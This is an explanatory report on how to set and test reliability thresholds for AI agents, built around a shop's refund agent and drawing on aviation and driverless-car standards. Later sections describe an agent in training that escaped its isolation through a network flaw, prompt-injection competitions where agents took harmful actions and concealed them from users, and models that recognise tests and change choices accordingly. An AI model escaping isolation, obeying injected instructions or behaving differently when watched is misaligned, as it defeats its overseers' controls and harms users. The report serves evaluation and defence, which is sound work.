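The numbers themselves are harder to borrow, because engineers wrote them for parts that fail at random. The ILO Encyclopaedia, a reference work on workplace safety, distinguishes random hardware failures, such as wear, from systematic faults. A systematic fault is an error of specification or design that makes a system fail under, for example, a particular combination of inputs. Engineers can estimate a random failure rate by running a thousand valves and counting how many stick. Lundteigen and Rausand present the SIL bands as targets for random hardware failures,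 and the FAA restricts its probabilities to hazards that are "statistically controllable".

A language model doesn't wear out. If the refund agent misreads the rule on gift cards, it may get nearly every gift-card request wrong. The shop can still measure a failure rate, but it will rise in January, when more customers return presents.

Systematic faults also undermine the usual way of reaching very low failure rates, which is to combine parts that fail independently. In one of the FAA's examples, a hidden fault is present one time in 1,000 and the remaining part fails once in a million hours, for a combined rate of once in a billion hours. The FAA asks for specific studies to show that such failures are independent.

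The shop might try the same thing with a second model that checks the first. If the agent gets 1% of requests wrong and the checker independently misses 1% of those errors, only one request in 10,000 goes wrong. If both models misread the same rule, the error rate stays close to 1%.

For complex aircraft systems, the FAA accepts that exhaustive testing may be impossible. It recommends development assurance instead, which means checking requirements, design and implementation with a rigour that depends on how bad a malfunction would be. The FAA also considers a calculated probability of one in a billion insufficient if experience shows that the failure can occur, and it doesn't allow any single failure to cause a catastrophe, however improbable that failure is.

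That last rule suits agents better than the one-in-a-billion figure does. The shop can design the system so that no single mistake by the model discloses a customer's data, for example by having ordinary code check the recipient of every email.

### People doing the same work

One of IMDA's suggestions is to use human performance as the benchmark. The shop already tolerates some mistakes from its staff, so if the agent makes no more mistakes than they do, and no worse ones, it is hard to argue that it is too dangerous for the job. This benchmark also means the shop doesn't have to assign a value to every type of harm.

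Road traffic offers the most developed example. Under the European Union's 2022 regulation on automated driving systems, a manufacturer must show that its vehicles will be no riskier than manually driven ones, both overall and in each safety-relevant traffic scenario. A car therefore can't make up for extra danger at crossings by being very safe on straight roads. Similarly, an agent could halve the shop's overall error rate and still do worse than staff on claims for damaged goods.

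The comparison also depends on which people the shop picks. Average drivers include drunk and tired ones. Under the EU regulation, manufacturers must take account, where data exist, of "competently and carefully driven manual vehicles", which is a higher standard. A footnote gives an indicative limit of one death per 10 million hours of operation. The JRC, the European Commission's research centre, explains that this figure comes from aggregate accident data and doesn't allow for how well careful drivers perform. A passenger who would otherwise have ridden with a careful bus driver could be worse off in a vehicle that only just meets the limit.

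Suppose the shop's staff get 2% of requests wrong on average and its best clerk gets 0.5% wrong. If the agent replaces the whole team, the average is the fair comparison, because it is the error rate customers get now. But if the best clerk handles all refunds above $500, the agent has to match that clerk on those refunds before it takes them over.

Error rates alone can also mislead. If staff make mistakes on 2% of requests and each mistake costs $30 on average, their mistakes cost 60 cents per request. If an agent makes mistakes on only 1% of requests but each costs $90 on average, its mistakes cost 90 cents per request. At 10,000 requests a month, the agent's mistakes cost $3,000 more than the staff's.

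To compare an agent with its staff, a shop needs a separate panel to decide the right answers, because clerks graded against their own decisions will score 100%. It should also give the staff and the agent the same requests. The JRC describes a similar difficulty with cars, where accident data rarely match the conditions in which a particular vehicle will operate.

The FAA does not consider it feasible to calculate the probability of pilot error. Error rates are easier to estimate for a refund desk because its staff make thousands of similar decisions a month.

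The main weakness of using human performance as the pass mark is that copies of an agent tend to make the same mistakes. Say ten clerks share the month's requests equally, and 500 of the requests involve a new rule on sale items. Each clerk has a 10% chance of misreading the rule and getting all 50 of their share of these requests wrong. An agent handling all 500 has the same 10% chance of misreading the rule, but would then get every one of them wrong.

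Both arrangements produce 50 wrong decisions on average, but the agent has a one in ten chance of getting all 500 wrong. The chance that all ten clerks independently misread the rule is one in ten billion. If a thousand shops of this size use the same agent with the same rule, a single misreading produces half a million wrong decisions in a month. A dishonest customer who finds a message that fools one copy can also try it on the rest.

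An error shared by every copy of the agent can at least be fixed with a single correction. Until then, the shop can reduce the damage by capping the refunds the agent may pay in a day, having staff check a sample, and starting with a small part of its traffic. A pass mark that compares only average error rates doesn't account for any of this, so the shop should also limit how much it could lose to a single cause.

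An agent that performs as well as humans may still not satisfy the public. The JRC notes that society is less willing to accept crashes by automated vehicles than by conventional ones, and suggests that manufacturers tighten their criteria over time.

### Laws and sector rules

If a law set the pass mark, the shop would not have to choose one, and a competitor could not gain an advantage with a laxer one. Real examples are scarce. IMDA mentions 95% accuracy in fraud detection as the kind of threshold a regulation may set, but it names no regulation that does so.

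China has a pass mark for chatbots and similar services. It comes from the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard on the safety of generative AI services that took effect in November 2025. According to a summary by the company Tech Jack Solutions, the standard calls for a bank of at least 500 questions that the service should refuse and another of at least 500 legitimate questions. Testers put 300 questions from each bank to the service, which must refuse at least 95% of the forbidden questions and no more than 5% of the legitimate ones.

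The two limits work well together because a service that refused everything would pass the first but fail the second. The first still allows a service to answer 15 of the 300 forbidden questions. A fixed percentage also means little unless the difficulty of the questions is fixed, because it is easier to refuse 95% of crude requests than 95% of cleverly disguised ones. Both limits apply only to what a service will answer, so an agent could meet them and still send money to the wrong person.

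In July, Yi (2026) reported in *全球首部智能体安全强制性国家标准正式立项* that the Chinese government had approved a project for a mandatory national standard on the safety of agents offered to the public. The drafters are supposed to turn broad safety limits into requirements that testers can check, but Yi reported no numerical thresholds.

Numerical limits, where they exist, tend to appear outside the binding text. The US rule on aircraft systems requires catastrophic failures to be "extremely improbable", and the one-in-a-billion figure appears in guidance that manufacturers may choose not to follow. The EU's figure for automated vehicles is in a footnote, and a manufacturer may use another metric if it can show that its vehicles pose no unreasonable risk. China's limits for generative AI are in a recommended standard, although regulators refer to it when they enforce the rules. *Cybersecurity Technology*,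 an English translation of the standard by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, includes a note that the stricter parts may be hard to enforce because competition is fierce and models change rapidly.

Officials can revise guidance more easily than law as they learn what is achievable, and guidance lets a manufacturer use a better method if it has one. But guidance gives the shop's customers little to rely on, and none of these numbers applies to an agent that issues refunds.

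### Could one threshold fit every agent?

IMDA argues that each organisation must set its own threshold, because risk depends on how an organisation uses a system and thresholds should reflect that risk.

Almost everyone accepts that risk depends on how a system is used, and the AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* agrees. Many also agree that thresholds should be set according to risk. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems as opposed to models* advises evaluators to choose thresholds that make a system fit for its purpose. The testing company Resaro tells organisations to base theirs on their own risk tolerance.

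However, limiting the risk to the shop can require a different threshold from limiting the risk to its customers. A smaller shop with 1,000 requests a month and the same $2,000 budget could accept 40 disclosures per million requests, ten times the larger shop's limit. Its expected loss would be the same, but each request would expose a customer to ten times the risk. Customers of a small shop have no obvious reason to accept less privacy, so for harms like this one, the threshold should be based on the risk to the person harmed.

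The premises show that a medical agent and a refund agent need different thresholds, but not that each organisation must set its own. A thousand refund agents could still share one threshold, and the organisations using them need not be the ones to choose it. Aviation, for example, has a different target for each class of severity, but airlines do not set those targets.

MLCommons (2026), a consortium of companies and researchers, has proposed something similar for agents. Its prototype "maturity ladder" sets reliability thresholds on a specific task for a sequence of principles, such as staying within defined boundaries. A product that meets the thresholds reaches a higher level, and buyers can compare it with other products for the same task.

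Shared classes are harder to define for agents than for aircraft. A flight hour means much the same on every airliner, and the British officials had an accident record to start from. Agents have no agreed unit of exposure, and a "customer service" class would group the refund agent with one that only gives opening hours. Classes would probably work better if they were based on the worst thing an agent can do, such as moving money or disclosing personal data. Someone other than the shop would have to check the classification, or the shop could choose an easy class instead of an easy threshold.

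The main objection to letting organisations set their own thresholds is that they will be tempted to choose easy ones. IMDA advises organisations to set their thresholds before testing, and to lower them afterwards only with proper justification, such as an added safeguard. This is good advice, but it doesn't stop an organisation from choosing a low threshold at the start.

Experience with how developers of advanced models set their risk limits is not encouraging. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades them on whether they state the severity and probability of the risk they tolerate, and whether they consult the public or regulators about it. One developer scored zero on both.

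The argument for letting the shop set its own thresholds is that it knows its business best and pays for its mistakes. This is convincing for wrong refunds, because the shop loses its own money if it tolerates too many, and nobody outside needs to tell it whether 0.5% or 1% is right. The argument fails for wrongful refusals, which save the shop money, and is weak for disclosures of data, which may harm the customer far more than they cost the shop.

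The EU's rules for automated vehicles show how to divide the decision. The manufacturer defines its own acceptance criteria, but it must consider existing accident data, not increase risk, and let an approval authority examine its case. For agents, this would mean letting the shop set the limit on wrong refunds and holding every agent of the same class to a common minimum standard for wrongful refusals and disclosures, which a shop could only make stricter.

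## How much testing it takes to show that a threshold is met

The shop can tolerate wrong refunds on at most 0.5% of requests and disclosures of a customer's data on at most four in a million. Two days of requests are enough to test the first limit. Testing the second limit the same way would require the agent to handle about 750,000 requests without a disclosure, and the shop needs more than six years to receive that many.

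### The zero-failure rule

If an agent fails on a share p of requests, it handles one randomly chosen request without failing with probability 1 − p. It handles n of them, chosen independently, with probability (1 − p)^n. For 95% confidence, n has to be large enough to bring this probability down to 5%:

(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

Since ln 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, the required number of trials, n, is about 3/p. An agent that fails at rate p or more would pass all n trials at most one time in twenty, so a clean record is good evidence of a failure rate below p.

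| Failure rate to rule out | Tests needed, with no failures | Time for the shop to receive that many requests |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 4 hours |
| 1% | 299 | 22 hours |
| 0.5% | 598 | 43 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 9 days |
| 4 per million | about 750,000 | over 6 years |

Commonly recommended test sets are much smaller than this. IMDA suggests at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one, with more edge cases where the risk is higher. Fifty tests without a failure rule out a failure rate above about 5.8%, and 200 rule out a rate above about 1.5%. Sets of this size will expose a common fault, but they can't show that an agent meets a limit of 0.5%.

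IMDA also estimates that detecting a 0.01% failure rate with 99.99% confidence takes roughly 10,000 prompts. The formula above gives about 92,000. With 10,000 prompts, the chance of seeing at least one failure is 63%.

A confidence level describes how the test performs and doesn't give the probability that a particular agent is good enough. Suppose suppliers submit 100 agents, of which 90 fail on 0.5% of requests and 10 fail on 0.1%. On average, 4.5 of the 90 and 5.5 of the 10 will get through 598 tests without a failure. So nearly half of the agents that pass have the failure rate the test was supposed to rule out.

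### The risk of rejecting a good agent

An agent that fails on 0.4% of requests meets the shop's limit and should pass, but it has only a 9% chance of getting through 598 tests without a failure (0.996^598). Even an agent that fails on 0.1% of requests, a fifth of the limit, passes only 55% of the time. To have a 90% chance of passing, an agent would need a failure rate of about 0.018%, or 1/28 of the limit.

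Quality engineers call the chance of accepting a bad product the consumer's risk and the chance of rejecting a good one the producer's risk. The zero-failure rule controls only the consumer's risk. The shop can reduce the producer's risk by running more tests and allowing some failures. All three plans below give an agent at the 0.5% limit about a 5% chance of passing.

| Tests | Failures allowed | Chance of passing at 0.4% | At 0.25% | At 0.1% |
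|---|---|---|---|---|
| 598 | 0 | 9% | 22% | 55% |
| 1,551 | 3 | 13% | 46% | 93% |
| 5,100 | 17 | 27% | 90% | over 99% |

Even the largest plan usually rejects the agent with a 0.4% error rate. The shop would need roughly 39,000 tests to accept that agent 90% of the time while still rejecting one with a 0.5% error rate. That much testing probably isn't worthwhile, because the two agents differ by ten wrong refunds a month.

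A test plan should name two failure rates, one at which an agent will nearly always fail the test and a lower one at which it will nearly always pass. If the plan names only the first, a supplier can't tell whether a failed test means that the agent is bad or that the test was too short, and the buyer may end up choosing a supplier whose agent passed by luck.

The same reasoning applies to pass marks that allow many failures. Litmus, a service for testing the Singapore government's applications, uses 1,600 prompts and a 95% pass mark. An application with 80 unsafe responses scores 95% and passes, but an application whose true rate of safe responses is 94.5% would also pass about 21% of the time. To show with 95% confidence that its true rate is at least 95%, an application can give at most about 65 unsafe responses, a score of 95.9%.

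The stricter rule can also give the wrong result, by failing an application that is better than required. One with a true rate of 96% would pass only about 58% of the time. The lenient rule may be the better choice where an unsafe response is merely embarrassing, as long as readers of the result know which rule the tester used.

### What the calculations assume

These numbers hold only if the test requests are a random sample of those the agent will face, and if each result is independent of the others. The agent must stay the same throughout, the evaluator must never be wrong, and the tester must fix the number of tests in advance and report every attempt. If a supplier quietly repeats the 598-test plan ten times with new requests, an agent at the limit has a 40% chance of passing at least once.

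Repairs cause a similar problem. Suppose the agent fails on the 400th request, and the supplier adds a line to the agent's instructions and runs the same 598 requests again. If the agent now passes them all, that shows the repair worked on a known case. To support the 0.5% limit, the agent has to pass 598 new requests, because the supplier has changed it and already knows the old ones.

### Repeated runs of the same task

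An agent may succeed on one attempt at a task and fail on the next, so testers often give it each task several times. This increases the number of results more than the amount of information. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* separates the variation between tasks, some of which are harder than others, from the variation between attempts at the same task. The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the share of the total variation that comes from differences between tasks.

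If an agent has the same 90% chance of success on every task, ρ is 0, and repeating a task gives as much information as running a new one. Repeated runs add no information when ρ is 1, as it is for an agent that always succeeds on 90% of tasks and always fails on the rest.

For cases in between, *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives the standard correction. With m runs per task, the tester divides the total number of runs by the design effect:

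design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

For 100 tasks with ten runs each and a correlation of 0.5 between runs of the same task, the design effect is 5.5, so the 1,000 runs are worth about 180 independent tests. More runs per task would add little, since 100 tasks at this correlation can't be worth more than 200 independent tests.

Rewording a request also produces correlated results. The shop might write 60 refund situations and have a language model phrase each in ten ways, for 600 tests. At a correlation of 0.5, these are worth about 109 independent tests, so if the agent passed them all, the shop could rule out a failure rate above 2.7%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* warns that this use of the design effect is only a first approximation, and recommends a beta-binomial model, which lets the failure rate differ from one situation to another. With the same correlation, that model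 gives a bound of 1.7%. Under either method, the shop would not have shown that its agent meets the 0.5% limit.

Repeated runs are more useful for comparing two versions of an agent on the same tasks. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) measured how much an agent's overall score changes between runs and found standard deviations of 0.7 to 1.8 percentage points. At the median standard deviation of 1.5 points, a tester needs about nine runs per agent to have an 80% chance of detecting a two-point improvement, and 36 to detect a one-point improvement. A team that requires each new version to score at least as well as the last could easily be misled if it runs each version only once.

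The number of runs also depends on how different the agents are. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) calculated how many runs it takes to tell differently configured agents apart. Its task on astronomy questions needed far more runs than the others, because almost every run relied on the same weak component and the configurations barely differed in score.

### Test tasks and real requests

Even if all 598 requests are different, they are a random sample only if the shop draws them at random from the traffic the agent will handle. Test writers tend to choose cases that are easy to grade, so the mix of requests in the test can differ from the mix in real use. Suppose the agent fails on 0.2% of ordinary returns and 5% of claims about missing parcels. If missing parcels make up 1% of the test and ordinary returns the rest, the agent's overall failure rate on the test is about 0.25%, well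 within the limit. If missing parcels make up 10% of real requests, the failure rate in use is 0.68%, which exceeds the limit.

An agent's accuracy on a fixed set of tasks and its accuracy on all the requests it may face are separate quantities with different uncertainties. Executive Gov's *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations* reports the view of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that evaluators often confuse different measures of performance or fail to quantify uncertainty properly.

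NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) recommends generalized linear mixed models. In a simple version, the chance that a system answers a question correctly depends on the system's ability and the question's difficulty, and the model treats the difficulties as a sample from a wider population. It can estimate how hard each question is and how much of the variation in results comes from each source. For the shop, such a model could show that a few situations cause most of the failures, but it could not make up for a kind of request missing from the test.

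### When the judge is wrong

Failures are rare in a good agent, so even a fairly accurate judge can flag more correct runs than real failures. Suppose the refund agent fails on 0.5% of 10,000 test runs, and a language model judges them. It catches 90% of the real failures (45 of 50) but also flags 2% of the correct runs (199 of 9,950).

| | Runs | Flagged as failures |
|---|---|---|
| Real failures | 50 | 45 |
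| Correct runs | 9,950 | 199 |
| Total | 10,000 | 244 |

The reported failure rate is 2.44%, nearly five times the true rate, and 199 of the 244 flagged runs are false alarms. Under the zero-failure rule, this agent would have almost no chance of passing, however good it was.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) sets out how to correct the estimate. People grade a separate set of runs that the judge has also graded, which gives an estimate of both of the judge's error rates. If s is the share of real failures that the judge catches, a the share of correct runs that it flags, and f the true failure rate, the reported rate r is:

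r = s·f + a·(1 − f), so f = (r − a) / (s − a)

In the example, f = (0.0244 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02) = 0.005, or 0.5%, which is the true rate.

The correction removes the bias, but a is only an estimate. If people check 500 correct runs and find that the judge flagged ten, the estimate is 2%, with a 95% interval from about 1% to 3.6%. The corrected failure rate is 1.6% if a is 1%, but falls below zero, which is impossible, if a is 3.6%. The shop could hardly tell from this whether its agent meets a limit of 0.5%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* therefore calls for a confidence interval that covers the uncertainty in both the test and the human-graded set.

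A weak judge that catches 60% of failures and flags 40% of correct runs has an s − a of only 0.2, so the correction multiplies any error in the reported rate by five. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) also warns against measuring a judge's errors on one model and applying the correction to another. A judge biased toward long answers, for example, may flag a new version of the agent less often just because its emails are longer. When two agents are nearly tied, even a modest bias left after correction can rank the worse one higher.

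At low failure rates, it is usually better to have people review every run the judge flags. In the example, this means 244 reviews instead of 10,000, and it removes all the false alarms but doesn't find the five failures the judge missed. If staff also check 598 of the unflagged runs and find nothing wrong, they can say with 95% confidence only that fewer than 0.5% of the unflagged runs are failures, which could still be 48 runs. Ordinary code is a better judge wherever it can decide the question, such as whether a refund was the right amount or an email went to the right recipient.

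### The same problem with driverless cars

Makers of driverless cars ran into this limit a decade ago. In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far such cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. American drivers were involved in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the zero-failure rule, a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was lower than that. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. To estimate its death rate to within 20%, the fleet would need to drive 8.8 billion miles.

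Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving self-driving cars before they went on sale could not by itself show whether they were safe. They called for other ways of demonstrating safety and for regulation that could adapt as evidence came in.

Since then, Waymo has collected a large amount of evidence by carrying passengers. Its researchers (Kusano et al., 2025) compared its cars' crash record over 56.7 million miles without a human driver with that of human drivers in the same cities. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes that caused a suspected serious injury or worse. The distance was still too short to show much about deaths, because at the death rate Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have had about a 54% chance of driving that far without a death.

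There was enough mileage to settle the question for injuries first because injuries are more common, which suggests that the shop should also record lesser failures of the same kind. Emails that the agent addresses to the wrong customer but a safeguard stops are far more common than disclosures, and a rise in their number is an early warning. But a low rate of minor failures doesn't prove a low rate of severe ones, since the two can have different causes. Regulators and insurers had also been counting human crashes for decades, which gave cars an advantage over agents.

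### Testing where the harm is

One response to the limit is to test some cases more heavily than others. Auditors, for example, often sample a company's accounts by the dollar instead of by the invoice. Suppose the shop's refund requests add up to $400,000 a month. The shop picks 598 of those dollars at random and tests the agent on the requests they belong to, so a $500 request is ten times as likely to be picked as a $50 one. If the agent handles them all correctly, the shop can say with 95% confidence that wrong decisions affect less than 0.5% of the money, or $2,000 a month, which is its budget for wrong refunds. The result holds even if the agent does worse on large refunds than on small ones, but it assumes that no mistake costs more than the sum requested.

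For disclosures, the shop could concentrate its tests on requests that could lead to one. Perhaps only 2% involve a second person's data, such as a gift sent to a friend. If the other 98% can't lead to a disclosure, a threshold of four per million requests overall is equivalent to 200 per million within the risky group. About 15,000 tests would then be enough, one-fiftieth of the original number.

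The reduction in testing depends entirely on the claim about the 98%. The shop can justify that claim if the agent's tools can't access a second customer's data in those cases. If the shop merely hasn't thought of a way for a disclosure to happen, the 15,000 tests provide no evidence about the ways it has overlooked. Weighted sampling lets the shop skip many uninformative tests, but the shop still needs to search for unknown kinds of failure.

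### Releasing the agent in stages

A second reply is to gather the evidence from real use. The agent might first propose refunds for staff to approve, then handle small refunds alone, and then take on the rest. Real requests are by definition the right sample, and while staff approve every payment, a mistake only takes up their time. If the staff really check each proposal, the shop has its evidence on wrong refunds after 598 requests without a wrong proposal, which takes less than two days.

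Staged release helps much less with rare failures. If the agent discloses data in 40 requests per million, ten times the limit, it still has a 67% chance of disclosing nothing in a month of full traffic. A supplier whose agent runs in a thousand shops of this size would reach 750,000 requests in a little over two days, but could use them as evidence only if the shops detected and reported disclosures and their agents were similar enough to count as one.

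Monitoring can detect changes in the agent or its customers, which no earlier test can do. In its March 2026 report on the challenges of monitoring deployed AI systems, NIST describes a growing need for monitoring as businesses and governments use AI more widely. But monitoring finds failures after they happen, so it can replace little of the testing for harms that the shop can't reverse, such as sending an address to a violent former partner. It can replace much of the testing for reversible harms, such as a wrong refund.

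### Adding safeguards

Layered safeguards can make it practical to show that a very low limit is met, because their failure rates may multiply. Suppose the agent tries to send data to the wrong person in fewer than one request in 1,000, and a separate check lets through fewer than one in 250 of those attempts. The combined rate is below four per million. Showing the first rate takes 2,995 tests without a failure and showing the second takes 748, for a total of 3,743. Testing the combined rate directly would take about 750,000. Each result has 95% confidence, so the confidence in both together is at least 90%.

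The check needs to be tested on 748 mistakes that the agent really makes, but an agent that makes one mistake per 1,000 requests would need about 748,000 requests to produce that many. Testers have to invent mistakes instead, and these may be easier to catch. This is a good reason to make the check simple. If a few lines of code compare the recipient with the address on the order, an engineer can read the code and see that it works for every recipient, which no number of samples could show.

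A recent incident at OpenAI shows both the value and the limits of layered safeguards. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, the company trains the model to behave as intended, isolates it, blocks dangerous requests and actions, and monitors it. On September 20, an agent in training used a flaw in a network service to get past the isolation and send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began looking at it three minutes later, but the job ran for another two and a half hours before the company stopped it. OpenAI has since added blocks in two independent layers and built a system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

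A second layer of safeguards reduced the harm from a flaw in the first, but only as fast as people could act. Safeguards can replace part of the proof that an agent rarely fails, but the whole system still needs testing, including how long it takes to stop.

### Safety cases

The shop now has several test results, a piece of code, some assumptions and a plan for monitoring. A safety case combines this evidence into one argument. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, describe it as an organised, defensible argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

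The shop's safety case might begin with the claim that its agent discloses data in fewer than four requests per million. Under that claim come the ones it depends on:

- The agent attempts a wrongful disclosure in fewer than one request in 1,000. The evidence is 2,995 clean tests.
- The test requests resemble real ones. The evidence is a comparison with last year's traffic.
- The email check stops every message to an address that is not on the order. The evidence is the code and an engineer's review of it.
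- The agent has no other way to send data out. The evidence is a list of its tools and permissions.

Anyone who doubts the conclusion can now identify the weakest claim. Here it is probably the second or the fourth, and more test runs would not fix either. The shop might also discover that the address on the order can be wrong, in which case a disclosure happens even though the third claim is true.

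OpenAI is working towards safety cases for its most advanced models. In September 2026, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). It called full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and conceded that they would be hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity. OpenAI was still working on a framework for the documentation. In November, its *Managing frontier AI risk* described the safeguards the company uses at each stage from training to release.

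日本時事新聞 reports that an OpenAI model must now pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and again before public release. The review covers both the model and its safeguards, and OpenAI may stop training or withhold a model if the evidence falls short. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it doesn't yet trust the model to behave safely. After public release, it relies more on the model's behaviour, on filters and on investigations of misuse. Like a safety case, the reviews are based on evidence, but the company's own bodies oversee them, so outsiders can't yet judge how demanding the standard is.

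Safety cases have failed in other industries. In 2006, a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official *Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger. The people who prepared it had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe, and treated the safety case largely as paperwork.

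A safety case can replace the required 750,000 clean tests when its other evidence is strong, for example when a check is simple enough to assess by reading it. If the only support for a claim is that nobody has seen a failure, the zero-failure rule still applies, and 598 clean tests can't rule out a failure rate below 0.5%.

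## When a measured rate does not carry over to real use

The shop can rely on its 598 clean tests only while real requests resemble the test requests and the agent in use is the one that passed. Fraudsters have no reason to send typical requests, an agent may behave differently when a request looks like a test, and the supplier may replace the model a week after the shop accepts it. Running more tests solves none of these problems, so the shop has to account for them in the threshold itself.

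### Attackers choose their inputs

The shop predicts ordinary failures by multiplying the failure rate by the number of requests. This method can't predict failures that someone causes on purpose. A wording that makes the agent pay a stranger might turn up by chance once in a billion requests, so a random sample would almost certainly miss it, but a fraudster who finds it can send it every day.

Security testers measure the attack success rate, the share of attempted attacks that make a system do what the attacker wants. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With a 1% success rate per attempt, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is about 63%.

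| Success rate per attempt | After 10 attempts | After 100 attempts | After 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 39% | 99% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 8.5% | 59% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The 0.5% and 8.5% come from a public competition that the security company Gray Swan ran with several AI developers and the British and American governments' AI institutes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the design and results. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as an email or a web page. The competition had 41 scenarios, in which agents used business tools, wrote code or operated a computer through its screen. In most scenarios, an attack counted as a success only if the agent took a specified harmful action and its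 final reply gave the user no sign of it.

Over three weeks, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times, or 3.2% of the time. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models have come out since, so these rates are dated.

The measured success rates also depend heavily on what the organisers counted. Participants could see how an agent responded before deciding whether to submit an attack for judging, and they submitted about 68,000. The success rate is therefore 3.2% of attempts but 12.8% of submissions. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but roughly half of those did not count because its reply failed to meet the judge's criteria, such as the requirement to hide the attack. In real use, a shop whose agent pays a stranger loses the money whether or not the reply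 meets those criteria.

The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, which is unlikely. Claude Opus 4.5 faced about 12,000 attempts in the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, or about 324 per scenario if participants spread them evenly. If each attempt had a 0.5% chance of success, participants should have broken about 30 of the 37 scenarios, but they broke only 13. They may have attempted some scenarios more than others, which could explain part of the difference, but the model was probably also much weaker in some situations than in others. The shop therefore needs a separate result for each thing an attacker might want, such as a refund to the wrong card or another customer's address.

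More effort would have produced more successes. For every model, successes grew roughly in line with attempts, with no sign that participants were running out of ideas. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an earlier, larger competition in which almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models and succeeded over 62,000 times. On a subset of its data, attackers got models to commit 20% to 60% of the targeted violations with one query. With ten queries, the figure approached 100% for most models.

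Competitors had an advantage over the shop's fraudsters because they could read the conversation up to the point of attack and knew exactly which action to aim for. But they had only one turn, while a customer can read the refund agent's reply and try something else. Dziemian and colleagues warn against treating their rates as measures of security in real use.

Testers can also measure an attacker's effort by how long an attack takes. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a British government announcement from December 2025, describes tests by the government's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI's testers needed minutes to find a general way around one model's safety rules and about 40 times as long, several hours, for a next-generation model. They could still get past the safeguards of every system they tested.

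Whether an attack works can depend on the language it is written in. In IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026), over 80 people from 14 countries tried to extract protected data from simulated applications. In one example, extracting the data took over an hour and 58 techniques in English but worked immediately in Khmer. The same prompt could also fail on one try and work on another, so a tester who tries each attack only once will miss some that work.

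A threshold for attacks therefore needs an attack budget, which sets how much effort the testers put in. For its hard gate, the shop might give two experienced testers 40 hours and 1,000 attempts in each language it serves, with every safeguard switched on. The agent passes if they never get it to refund someone who did not place the order. The shop should also state what the testers know about the agent, since withstanding attacks from outsiders is weaker evidence than withstanding attacks from people who have read the agent's instructions.

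If 1,000 test attempts to get a fraudulent refund from a shop's agent all fail, the result only rules out a success rate above about 0.3% for attackers like those in the test. At 0.3%, a fraudster who makes 1,000 attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. If the shop blocks an account after five suspicious requests, the chance per account falls to 1.5%, but someone with 200 accounts can still make 1,000 attempts and has the same 95% chance. The test should therefore include at least as many attempts as a determined fraudster could make. A daily cap on refunds limits the loss if an attack still succeeds.

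### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is an AI system's ability to recognise that it is being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. In 96% of runs in one of AISI's pre-release tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026).

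The 96% figure means that the test contains very little evidence of how the model behaves when it doesn't consider that it might be in a test. It doesn't mean that 96% of the results are wrong, because a model can consider the possibility and dismiss it, or conclude that it is in a test and carry on as it would have otherwise. If a sceptical buyer counted only the other 4% of runs, 500 runs would shrink to about 20, and 20 runs without a failure rule out only a failure rate above 14%. Counting only those runs is probably too harsh, because the model may have the same suspicion during real work.

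An Anthropic measure described in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) comes closer to the effect on behaviour. An investigator examines the model's internal states during automated audits, and a judge then assesses whether the model treated the situation as a test and let that shape a substantive choice. This happened in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, against 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without that estimate, a buyer can't tell whether to adjust the score up or down.

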